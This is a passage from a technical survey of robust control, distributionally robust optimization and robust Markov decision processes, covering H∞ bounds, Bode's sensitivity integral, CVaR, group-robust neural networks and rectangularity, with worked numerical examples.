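An H∞ bound covers a whole set of such mistakes. If the unmodeled part of the plant returns a push whose size, measured as the square root of its energy, is at most g times that of z, the system remains stable as long as g times the amplification is below 1. For the average-optimal gain of 2.41, the limit on g is 0.54. This limit is exact because the system x' = 1.21x + 0.5u differs from the model by that amount, and the gain of 2.41 just fails to bring it back to zero. For the gain of 7.01, the limit is 0.85.

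The game also has a reading in terms of averages. In a discrete-time version, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) shows that the best controller for the game is also the best one for a risk-sensitive problem with random noise. A risk-sensitive designer still takes an average, but of an exponential of the cost, so rare disasters weigh heavily. For these linear systems, planning against an opponent and averaging with a strong dislike of disasters lead to the same policy. (For nonlinear systems, which seldom have a neat formula for Y, a learning algorithm can play the disturbance, as in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025).)

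### The sensitivity integral

A disturbance can be a slow push or a fast vibration, and feedback handles the two differently. The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the fraction of a disturbance at frequency ω, added to the plant's output, that remains once the feedback acts. A value of 0.2 means that feedback removes 80% of it, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that a controller cannot choose these values freely. For any controller that keeps the system stable,

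$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(\omega)| \, d\omega = \pi \sum_i \text{Re}(p_i)$$

where the $p_i$ are the rates at which the plant and controller diverge if left alone. For a stable plant with a stable controller the total is zero, so every reduction at some frequencies requires an equal increase, on this logarithmic scale, at others. For an unstable one the total is positive, and the increases must outweigh the reductions. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, trace the constraint to the difference in speed between the system with feedback and the system without it.

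The formula applies only if the combined response of the plant and controller falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Real hardware meets this condition, but the one-state example does not, because it assumes an actuator that responds instantly. The next table therefore adds an actuator with a lag of 0.1 time units, which makes the integral equal to π for every gain. The last column keeps the instant actuator and gives the longest fixed delay the control signal can have before the system becomes unstable, which is $\arccos(1/k)/\sqrt{k^2 - 1}$.

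| Gain | Sensitivity to a constant disturbance | Highest sensitivity at any frequency | Longest delay before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 0.52 |
| 3.10 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| 7.01 | 0.17 | 1.46 | 0.21 |

The controller with the best worst-case amplification is the easiest to destabilize with a delay. A delay of 0.3 destabilizes this controller, which has a gain of 7.01, but not the average-optimal controller. The H∞ guarantee does not cover this case because it only covers errors of up to 85%, and a delay can reverse fast signals, which is an error of 200%. An opponent who can delay the control signal would therefore do better against the H∞ controller than against the average-optimal one. Adding delays to the uncertainty set would protect against this, but the new design would resist slow pushes less well.

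Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture titled *Respect the Unstable*, treats the integral as a conservation law. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. He argues that designers must fit all of the increase below the "available bandwidth", the frequency limit up to which a physical system behaves precisely as modeled. Some theorists had argued that the law hardly matters, since a designer can spread the increase thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. Stein replies that this would require the system to behave precisely as modeled over that whole range.

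His main case is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose, for efficiency at supersonic speeds, and at subsonic speeds its pitch could diverge at a rate of 6 per second. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. He put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and asked for good control up to 3. If the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to 3, stays flat up to 40 and is 1 beyond that, the integral fixes the height of the flat part:

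$$M = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{6\pi + 3}{40}\right) \approx 1.73$$

where p is the rate of divergence, $\Omega_1$ is the limit of good control and $\Omega_a$ is the available bandwidth. Stein's more detailed version of this design had a phase margin of 35 degrees, and the military standard was 45. Several teams had searched for a controller that met the standard and found none, and the aircraft flew only because it was granted an exemption. It completed 374 test flights without an accident.

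Grauer, at NASA, rechecked this analysis with detailed models in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. He confirmed the figure of 40 but traced the limit mainly to the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, and is not fixed by the hardware as Stein had assumed. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, estimates based on its hardware alone were too optimistic. He concluded that the integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

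Stein also warns that the H∞ guarantee holds for disturbances of any size only because the equations assume that the control signal can be as large as necessary. If u in the one-state example can never exceed 1 in size, no controller can bring x back once it passes 1, since x then grows faster than u can reduce it. Any unstable plant with limited actuators has states from which no controller can recover. Investigators attributed the 1989 landing crash of a Saab JAS-39 fighter prototype to unstable oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. Another JAS-39 crashed in 1993 for similar reasons.

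### How optimal and robust control merged

The H∞ norm became popular mainly as a way to deal with model errors. Doyle explained in 1996 that it could describe both the size of a model error and the amplification of a disturbance, so engineers could treat the two problems together. He called this a compromise on performance. Taken literally, the H∞ view of noise assumes an opponent who concentrates all the noise at the plant's most sensitive frequency. Doyle thought this assumption would be misguided if it did not also let engineers treat noise and model errors together.

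The mathematics of the two fields came together in the 1980s. The first general solution to the H∞ problem, in 1984, required solving several large matrix equations and produced complicated controllers. In 1988, Keith Glover and Doyle published much simpler formulas that closely resembled the LQG ones. Later proofs used the standard tools of optimal control, including the completion of squares shown above. Safonov and Fan credit E. F. Mageirou and Y. C. Ho with a version of the game-theoretic approach in 1977, which other researchers rediscovered ten years later.

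The last step was to treat ordinary noise as random instead of adversarial. Engineers wanted a controller that minimizes the average cost under random noise for the worst plant in a set of possible plants. This is the general robust objective applied to plants. By 1996, Doyle considered the problem of testing whether a controller meets this standard essentially solved, largely because of Fernando Paganini's method of describing random noise as a set of typical signals. Some questions about designing such controllers were still open.

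## Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) also averages over chance while guarding against a wrong model, but here the model in doubt is a probability distribution. The designer chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

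θ is the decision, such as the settings of a classifier, z is a possible case, and ℓ(θ, z) is the resulting loss. If the set contains a single distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary expected-value optimization. If it contains every distribution over the possible cases, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the case with the highest loss, and the formula reduces to robust optimization.

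*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. An ambiguity set defined by only those two values can contain very different distributions. For example, demand that is 50 or 150 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as demand that is 125 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Later researchers therefore built ambiguity sets from distributions close to recorded data.

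### A shift in the population

Suppose a classifier serves a population that is 90% majority and 10% minority. Classifier X errs on 2% of the majority and 40% of the minority. Classifier Y errs on 6% of the majority and 12% of the minority. The table shows each classifier's overall error as the minority's share changes and the error rate within each group stays the same.

| Minority share | Error of X | Error of Y |
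|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| 12.5% | 6.75% | 6.75% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 40% | 12% |

A designer who trusts the 10% estimate of the minority's share picks X, while one whose ambiguity set allows a share above 12.5% picks Y and accepts a price of robustness of 0.8 points. An underestimate of just over 2.5 points is enough to make Y the better choice, because X is so much worse on the minority.

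### Reweighting the data

One way to build an ambiguity set is to let an adversary change how often each recorded case occurs. Let P be the distribution of the recorded data, and let r(z) be the factor by which the adversary's distribution Q multiplies the probability of case z. A φ-divergence measures the distance from P to Q as the average of φ(r) under P, where φ is a convex function that equals zero at r = 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(r) = r ln r, and the chi-squared divergence uses φ(r) = (r − 1)². The ambiguity set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius δ.

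With the chi-squared divergence, the worst case has a simple formula. Take four recorded cases with losses 1, 2, 3 and 6, which have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5. Write r = 1 + u. The factors must average 1, so u averages zero, and the reweighted mean is 3 plus the average of u(ℓ − 3). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of δ times the standard deviation of the losses, so

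$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] + \sqrt{\delta \, \mathrm{Var}_{P}(\ell)}$$

For δ = 0.14, the worst mean is 3.7. The adversary reaches it by multiplying the four probabilities by 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.6. The formula is exact as long as no factor has to be negative, which here holds for δ up to 0.875.

Minimizing the loss under the worst reweighting therefore amounts to adding a variance penalty to the average loss. Adding the penalty directly usually produces a problem with many local minima, even if the loss is convex. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, instead solve the robust version, which stays convex, so standard methods find its best solution.

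Their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so the penalty covers only sampling error and the method approaches ordinary averaging as data accumulate. In their classification experiments, the method performed better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

A designer who expects the future population to differ from the recorded one must keep the radius fixed. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this can require much more data. With the chi-squared divergence, the estimation error still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it requires about four times as much data. If φ grows only as fast as $r^{1.25}$, which allows the adversary larger weights, halving the error requires about 32 times as much. They also prove that no other method can do substantially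 better in the worst case.

### The dual form and conditional value at risk

For a general divergence, the adversary chooses factors r to maximize the average of rℓ, subject to two limits: the factors must average 1, and the average of φ(r) must not exceed δ. Linear programming duality removed the opponent from the budgeted constraint in robust optimization, and a similar argument works here. Attach a price η to the total weight and a price λ ≥ 0 to the divergence. The adversary's payoff becomes

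$$\lambda\delta + \eta + \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[ r(\ell - \eta) - \lambda\varphi(r) \right]$$

For any factors that respect the limits, this is at least as large as the average of rℓ. The adversary can now maximize separately for each case. Write φ*(t) for the largest value of rt − φ(r) over all r ≥ 0, a function called the conjugate of φ. Each case then contributes λφ*((ℓ − η)/λ). Every pair of prices gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the lowest bound is the dual form:

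$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\, \eta} \; \lambda\delta + \eta + \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[ \lambda \varphi^{*}\left( \frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda} \right) \right]$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this bound is exact for the KL and chi-squared divergences whenever δ is positive. The designer can then minimize over θ, λ and η together, without having to solve the opponent's maximization problem.

For the KL divergence, φ*(t) is $e^{t-1}$. Solving for the best η leaves

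$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda\delta + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[ e^{\ell/\lambda} \right]$$

This is an exponential average of the loss, like the one in risk-sensitive control. The adversary's factors are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so they grow much faster with the loss than the chi-squared factors, which grow linearly. If very large losses are too common, the exponential average is infinite and the KL worst case is useless.

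The adversary can also face a cap on each factor instead of a budget. Suppose no case may count more than 1/α times as much as in the data. With a price η on total weight, the adversary gives the full factor 1/α to every case whose loss exceeds η and zero to every case whose loss is lower. The dual is

$$\min_{\eta} \; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[ \max(\ell - \eta, 0) \right]$$

This quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the four losses and α = 1/2, setting η = 2 gives 2 + 2 × (1 + 4)/4 = 4.5, the mean of the two largest losses, 3 and 6. Any subgroup that makes up at least α of the data corresponds to a reweighting within the cap. CVaR is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every such subgroup, including those nobody has identified.

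The chi-squared set lies between averaging and CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper gives its dual as

$$\min_{\eta} \; \eta + \sqrt{1+\delta} \, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[ \max(\ell - \eta, 0)^2 \right]}$$

For the four losses and δ = 0.14, the best η is −2, and the formula again gives 3.7. All four losses exceed −2, so all contribute to it. Once δ passes 0.875, η rises above 1 and the smallest loss stops contributing, because the adversary has given that case zero weight. A larger radius thus shifts the objective from the average toward the tail.

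### Moving the data

KL and chi-squared sets only reweight cases already in the data, so if the highest flood on record is 3 meters, no such set around that record includes a 4-meter flood. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes this objection and proposes sets based on the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The simplest version of the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance one must move the sand to turn one pile into the other.

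An adversary limited by a Wasserstein radius moves recorded cases to nearby values instead of changing how often they occur. This can raise the average loss by at most the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. If damage increases by at most 2 units per meter of water and the radius is half a meter, the worst-case average is at most 1 unit above the recorded average. The bound is exact for many linear prediction models, including logistic regression. The penalty from a Wasserstein set therefore depends on how steep the loss is, while the penalty from a chi-squared set depends on how much the loss varies.

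At radius zero the set contains only the recorded data, and at a large enough radius it contains every possible case, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes. Some decisions become very simple at large radii. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that, as the Wasserstein radius around past returns grows, it is best in the limit for investors to split their money equally among all available assets.

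The budget limits the average distance, so with four records and a radius of half a meter, an adversary can raise one record by 2 meters and leave the others unchanged. A stricter version, the type-∞ distance, prevents any record from moving more than the radius. For the two-stage problems that Dai and Ho study, using this version is equivalent to protecting against small disturbances around each data point. It is also close to defending against perturbed single inputs, such as a photograph altered to fool a classifier.

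Wasserstein sets are harder to compute with than divergence sets. Duchi and Namkoong pointed out in 2018 that Wasserstein sets had tractable forms only under restrictive conditions, while divergence sets could be handled efficiently even in large learning problems.

### When the method reduces to ordinary training

In classification, an uncertainty set that allows any reweighting of cases can lead to the same choice as minimizing average error. CVaR with α = 10% measures a classifier's error rate on its worst tenth of cases. Suppose classifier X errs on 5.8% of all cases. Its worst tenth contains all of these errors, so its CVaR is 58%. If classifier Y's CVaR is 66%, X has the lower CVaR even though Y treats the minority far better, because the worst tenth contains errors scattered across the population rather than isolating the minority group.

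Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this happens for φ-divergences in general. A classifier gets each case either right or wrong, so the adversary gives every misclassified case the same higher weight. The resulting error depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it, so both rank classifiers the same way. Once the adversary can put all its weight on errors, every classifier has 100% error and they can no longer be ranked.

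Developers train with a smoother loss instead of one that only counts errors, but this does not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the robust method has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and scalar outputs, as in two-class problems, any solution the robust method converges to is also one that ordinary training could converge to with some steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making it robust to distribution shift.

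Their remedy was to restrict the adversary. The user sorts the data into groups, and the adversary must give every case in a group the same factor. For a small chi-squared radius, the worst-case error is then

$$\text{average error} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of error across groups}$$

The standard deviation is 11.4 points for X and 1.8 for Y. Y therefore has the better worst case once δ exceeds about 0.007, the radius at which the minority's share can reach 12.5%.

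Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight data sets, in 12 comparisons, with a KL radius of 0.5. The unrestricted method had a higher ordinary error than standard training in all 12, and a lower error under the worst shift in group shares (the shifted error) in only two. The grouped method had a lower shifted error than standard training in 11. On the Adult data set, standard training had an ordinary error of 15.3% and a shifted error of 30.4%, while the grouped method had 18.7% and 19.1%.

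On one version of the satellite-image data, however, the grouped method raised ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% without lowering the shifted error. The test also used the same groups and radius as the training, so it measured protection only against the shift the designers had assumed.

### Group-robust neural networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied grouped training to large neural networks. Their ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so the worst-case loss is simply the loss of the worst group. They chose three tasks in which a misleading cue usually predicts the right answer:

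- In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, it must tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, which correlates with gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral toward another. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and the smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

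During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. It scales each group's contribution to the network's updates by that group's weight. This added less than 5% to the running time.

Group-robust training often failed with standard settings. Both it and ordinary training classified nearly every training example correctly, and on CelebA both got 41.1% of the worst group right in testing. Group-robust training did better on Waterbirds, with 76.9% against 60.0%, but barely better on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the adversary's reweighting has little effect. The failure appears only on new examples, because the network has in effect memorized the rare cases without learning a rule that covers them.

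Strong regularization keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, so accuracy on one group trades off against accuracy on others. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on large network weights by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare groups, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, while group-robust training reached 84.6% and 86.7%. The larger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did, with 77.7% for group-robust training against 66.0% for ordinary training.

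The table gives results with all methods tuned for worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. "Resampled" training shows the network each group equally often.

| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, group-robust | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, resampled | Worst group, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
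| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group-robust training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Suppose the population either stays as it was or shifts entirely to whichever group a model handles worst. If C is the average accuracy lost and L is the worst-group accuracy gained, group-robust training gives higher expected accuracy when the probability of that shift exceeds C/(C + L), which is about 5% for CelebA and 11% for the other two tasks.

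Resampling did nearly as well on the two image tasks, so much of the gain there comes from giving rare groups more weight, which a designer can do while still optimizing an average. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the robust solution is also optimal under some fixed reweighting. The worst-case choice then also optimizes expected value under the least favorable distribution. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a case in which every fixed reweighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 while the robust solution achieves 0.6.

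Later papers still use the method and attach the same conditions to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats that low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee high test accuracy, and that without strong regularization the trained classifier can be as biased as an ordinary one. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which some groups never appear in training, and finds that ordinary training typically does worst on those groups. The worst group's error depends on how much the classifier relies on the misleading cue, such as the background, relative to the real one, such as the bird. Reweighting cannot fix this directly, since an unseen group has no examples to weight.

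The need for group labels is another limitation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites several methods that aim to work with fewer labels or none, and some that retrain only a network's last layer. Other work focuses on the ambiguity sets. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops tractable approximations for problems that combine several such sets, possibly of different types.

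### Population shifts and deliberate opponents

Like the budget guarantee in robust optimization, a DRO guarantee holds even against someone who has studied the classifier, as long as the population they produce stays inside the ambiguity set. This assumption is reasonable when a hospital starts to admit older patients, but poor when someone wants the classifier to fail.

An opponent who picks cases one by one can look for a single case that classifier Y gets wrong and submit it every time, pushing Y's error to 100%. The 12% bound on Y's error holds for any mixture of majority and minority, but only if the distribution of cases within each group stays the same.

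Enlarging a divergence set does not help. Putting all the weight on cases that make up a fraction p of the data gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so Hu and colleagues' radius of 0.5 allows this only for cases that make up at least 61% of the data. If the opponent's chosen case made up 0.01% of the data, the radius would have to be 9.2. At that radius X and Y both have a worst-case error of 100%, so the designer can no longer tell them apart. If the case never appeared in the data, no radius is large enough.

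As with budgeted sets built from past costs, the recorded data may no longer apply once people react to the system. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) can represent such a reaction by letting the ambiguity set vary with the decision, but the designer must specify in advance how it varies. The designer has no such description for an opponent who looks for a new weakness after each repair.

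## Robust Markov decision processes

Most distributionally robust problems involve one decision, or a classifier that handles each case separately. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of decisions that affect later ones, and most reinforcement learning assumes one. At each step the decision maker, or controller, observes a state s, such as the stock in a warehouse, and chooses an action a, such as the size of an order. The probability of the next state s' depends only on s and a, and the controller receives a reward r(s, a, s'). The controller aims to maximize the expected return, with a discount factor γ as before.

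These transition probabilities are usually estimated from past data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces each estimated distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}(s, a)$. As before, a policy's score is its expected return when an adversary picks the most harmful distributions from these sets. An MDP with such sets is called a robust MDP.

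Suppose a machine earns 5 per round at low speed. At high speed it earns 8 if it does not jam and nothing if it does. The estimated chance of no jam is 0.9, so high speed averages 7.2 under that estimate. If the true chance could be as low as 0.7, high speed still guarantees an average of 5.6 and remains the better choice. If it could be as low as 0.6, the guaranteed average is 4.8 and low speed is better. The two speeds are equally good when the lowest possible chance is 0.625.

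### The robust Bellman equation

The choice is harder when a jam has consequences. Suppose a jam also stops the machine for the whole of the next round, and the operator runs it indefinitely with γ = 0.9. Write V(s) for the best guaranteed return from state s. The robust Bellman equation says that

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

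The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. Robust value iteration solves the robust equation by starting with V = 0 in every state, computing the right-hand side for each state, using the results as the new V, and repeating. If the largest error in the old values is e, the largest error in the new ones is at most γe, so with γ = 0.9 it shrinks by at least 10% on each pass.

The table shows the first three passes when the chance of no jam can fall to 0.7.

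| Pass | Low speed | High speed, worst case | Value when running | Value when jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.04 | 9.13 | 10.04 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 14.04 | 13.29 | 14.04 | 9.04 |
| Limit | 50 | 49.25 | 50 | 45 |

On the second pass, for example, high speed is worth 0.7 × (8 + 0.9 × 5.6) + 0.3 × 0 = 9.13. High speed is worth more than low speed on the first pass, which counts only one round, but less on every later pass, because a jam then also loses the next round's earnings. The chance of no jam at which the two speeds are worth the same rises from 0.625 to 0.76.

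An operator who always uses high speed earns 66.1 if the chance is 0.9 and 44.1 if it is 0.7. Low speed earns 16.1 less under nominal conditions and 5.9 more in the worst case. By the earlier formula C / (C + L), low speed is worthwhile only if the chance is more than 73% likely to be 0.7 rather than 0.9.

Data can set the size of the ambiguity set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann and colleagues use an observed history to build a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, and look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. If the machine avoided a jam in 18 of 20 trials, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 0.70 to 0.97, and the robust choice is low speed. After 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to 0.85 to 0.93, and the robust choice is high speed.

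The inner minimum is easy here because there are only two outcomes. In general it is a small distributionally robust problem for every state and action, and the dual forms described for divergence sets reduce it to a search over one or two numbers. Iyengar found that robust value iteration typically takes longer than the ordinary kind by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that with KL sets robustness costs practically no extra computing. (When there are too many states to list, a neural network has to stand in for the table of values.)

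### Rectangularity

In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary minimizes the return separately for each state and action. This is valid only if a choice in one place never limits the choices available elsewhere or later, a property that Iyengar calls rectangularity. The return from any step is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. If earlier choices do not limit later ones, the worst case of this sum is the worst immediate choice followed by the worst later ones, and the controller can work backward one step at a time. If they do, the adversary may do less harm now to do more later, and a step-by-step calculation no longer gives the right answer.

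Rectangularity can make the adversary too strong. Suppose a stall sells umbrellas one day and ice cream the next. Umbrellas earn 8 only if it rains, and ice cream earns 8 only if it stays dry. The chance of rain, w, is the same on both days, and the owner knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected total is 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8 for any w. In a rectangular model, the adversary can choose the chance of rain separately for each day, so it picks 30% for the umbrella day and 70% for the ice cream day, and the guarantee falls to 4.8. If the owner could rent the stall out for 3 a day, renting would be optimal in the rectangular model, with a total of 6, even though selling has an expected total of 8 for any w.

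A model that keeps w the same on both days avoids this, but models with shared unknowns can be very hard to solve. Even computing the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that make every clause in a list true. A clause is a condition such as "x or y or not z". Satisfiability can be turned into a worst-case problem by treating each variable as an unknown probability between 0 and 1. The process picks a clause at random and goes through its terms in order, stopping with probability x at the term "x" and with probability 1 − z at "not z". It earns 1 only if it gets through the whole clause without stopping. The adversary can hold the return to zero only by making the process certain to stop in every clause, which it can do exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. Since satisfiability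 is NP-hard, computing this worst case is too. In a rectangular model, the adversary could set x to 1 in one clause and 0 in another, so the worst case would always be zero.

Rectangularity therefore makes the problem easy to solve by replacing it with a more pessimistic one. Moos and colleagues note that methods based on uncertain transitions need assumptions like this to remain tractable. Researchers have since proposed intermediate conditions that restrict the adversary more tightly but keep the problem tractable.

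### Whether the adversary sees the action

Iyengar's sets satisfy a condition now called SA-rectangularity, which gives the adversary a separate choice for each state-action pair. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is equivalent to letting the adversary see the action first. In their example of a shop ordering stock, the adversary can make demand low whenever the order is large and high whenever it is small, although real customers do not know what the shop ordered. Under a weaker condition called S-rectangularity, the adversary makes one choice per state that covers all the actions, so demand can depend on the current stock but not on the new order.

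In the left-right game, an SA-rectangular adversary sees the draw before moving, so the best guarantee is 4. An S-rectangular adversary has to move before the draw, so the guarded mixture still guarantees 4.55. Iyengar proved that the controller never needs to randomize under SA-rectangularity, while Wiesemann and colleagues showed that the best policy may need to randomize under S-rectangularity.

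### One model for the whole run or a new one at each step

How often the adversary may choose a model from the ambiguity set is a separate assumption. A machine with an unknown but constant fault has one true model for the whole run, whereas an opponent who changes tactics can pick a new model at each step.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that amounts to choosing between two doors. One door gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and the controller then returns to choose again. Choosing a door pays nothing in itself and the reward comes one step later, so the first reward is discounted by γ, the second by γ³, and so on. The adversary decides which door is good. With γ = 0.9, the controller's guaranteed return depends on the adversary's powers:

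- If the adversary decides once, the controller picks a door at random, learns which is good and uses that door from then on. The first trial averages 0 and every later one earns 1, for a return of γ³/(1 − γ²), or 3.84.
- If the adversary decides again on each visit, knowing which door was good last time is useless. The controller can do no better than toss a fair coin every time, for a return of 0.
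- If the set is SA-rectangular, the adversary can make both doors bad, and the return is −γ/(1 − γ²), or −4.74.

The robust Bellman equation for S-rectangular sets gives a value of 0 in this problem. This is correct if the adversary can keep changing the doors, but 3.84 too low if the adversary cannot. The equation yields a memoryless policy, which uses only the current state, and when the doors stay fixed, a controller with memory can do better by learning.

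Such learning is impossible if the adversary may also choose mixtures of the two models. The adversary can then make each door good half the time on every visit, so the controller has nothing to learn and the return is 0, even if the mixture stays fixed for the whole run.

Wang and colleagues analyze the possible combinations of what the controller and its opponent may remember. The table gives their results for a controller who remembers everything. "Yes" means that in every problem some memoryless policy does as well as any policy with memory, or comes arbitrarily close, and "No" means that in some problems memory helps.

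| Adversary chooses | Controller may randomize | One model for the whole run | New model at each step | Also reacts to past play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per state and action | Either way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Per state, mixtures allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Per state, mixtures not allowed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Per state, either way | No | No | No | Yes |

The result in the last row arises because a controller who may not randomize can use a chance event from earlier in the run as a coin toss. Only an adversary who reacts to past play can anticipate the outcome. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) extends part of this theory to problems with continuous states, such as the position of a robot. Memoryless policies remain optimal in these problems when the adversary and the controller can both use the whole history, and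 when both can use only the current state and time.

Wang and colleagues recommend modeling an adversary who reacts to the past when the real system has hidden variables, even if there is no human opponent. For example, if wear makes a machine more likely to jam and the operator cannot observe the wear, the chance of a jam will seem to depend on the machine's history.

The August 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper proposes a policy for the case where the adversary must keep one model and cannot randomize among models. The policy first tries every action in every state a set number of times, then estimates the fixed model and follows the best policy for that estimate. If the controller can get from any state to any other under every allowed model, the average loss per step compared with the best possible policy shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The loss from exploring can still be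 considerable over shorter horizons.

That policy is dangerous against an opponent who can adapt. In the door example, the opponent could wait for the first trial and then swap the doors for good. The controller would keep choosing the door that used to be good, for a return of −3.84. The coin-tossing policy earns 0 against this opponent and gives up 3.84 against one who never changes. The designer has to decide which opponent is more likely before choosing a method, because the two models can lead to opposite policies from the same ambiguity set.

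### How much data a robust policy needs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that learning a robust policy can take more or less data than learning a standard one, depending on how the uncertainty set measures distance from the nominal model. In their setting, the learner draws the same number of samples from a simulator for every state and action, estimates the nominal transition probabilities and runs robust value iteration. The uncertainty sets are SA-rectangular, and the learner's guaranteed return must come within ε of the best possible guaranteed return.

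They compared two distances, total variation and the chi-squared divergence. The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a radius of 0.2 allows the machine's chance of no jam to fall from 0.9 to 0.7. In the table, n is the number of state-action pairs, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

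| Goal | Samples needed | Relative to ordinary learning at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Best average return | n / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Robust, total variation radius 0.2 | n / ((1 − γ)² × 0.2 × ε²) | 1/20 |
| Robust, chi-squared radius 1 | n / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |

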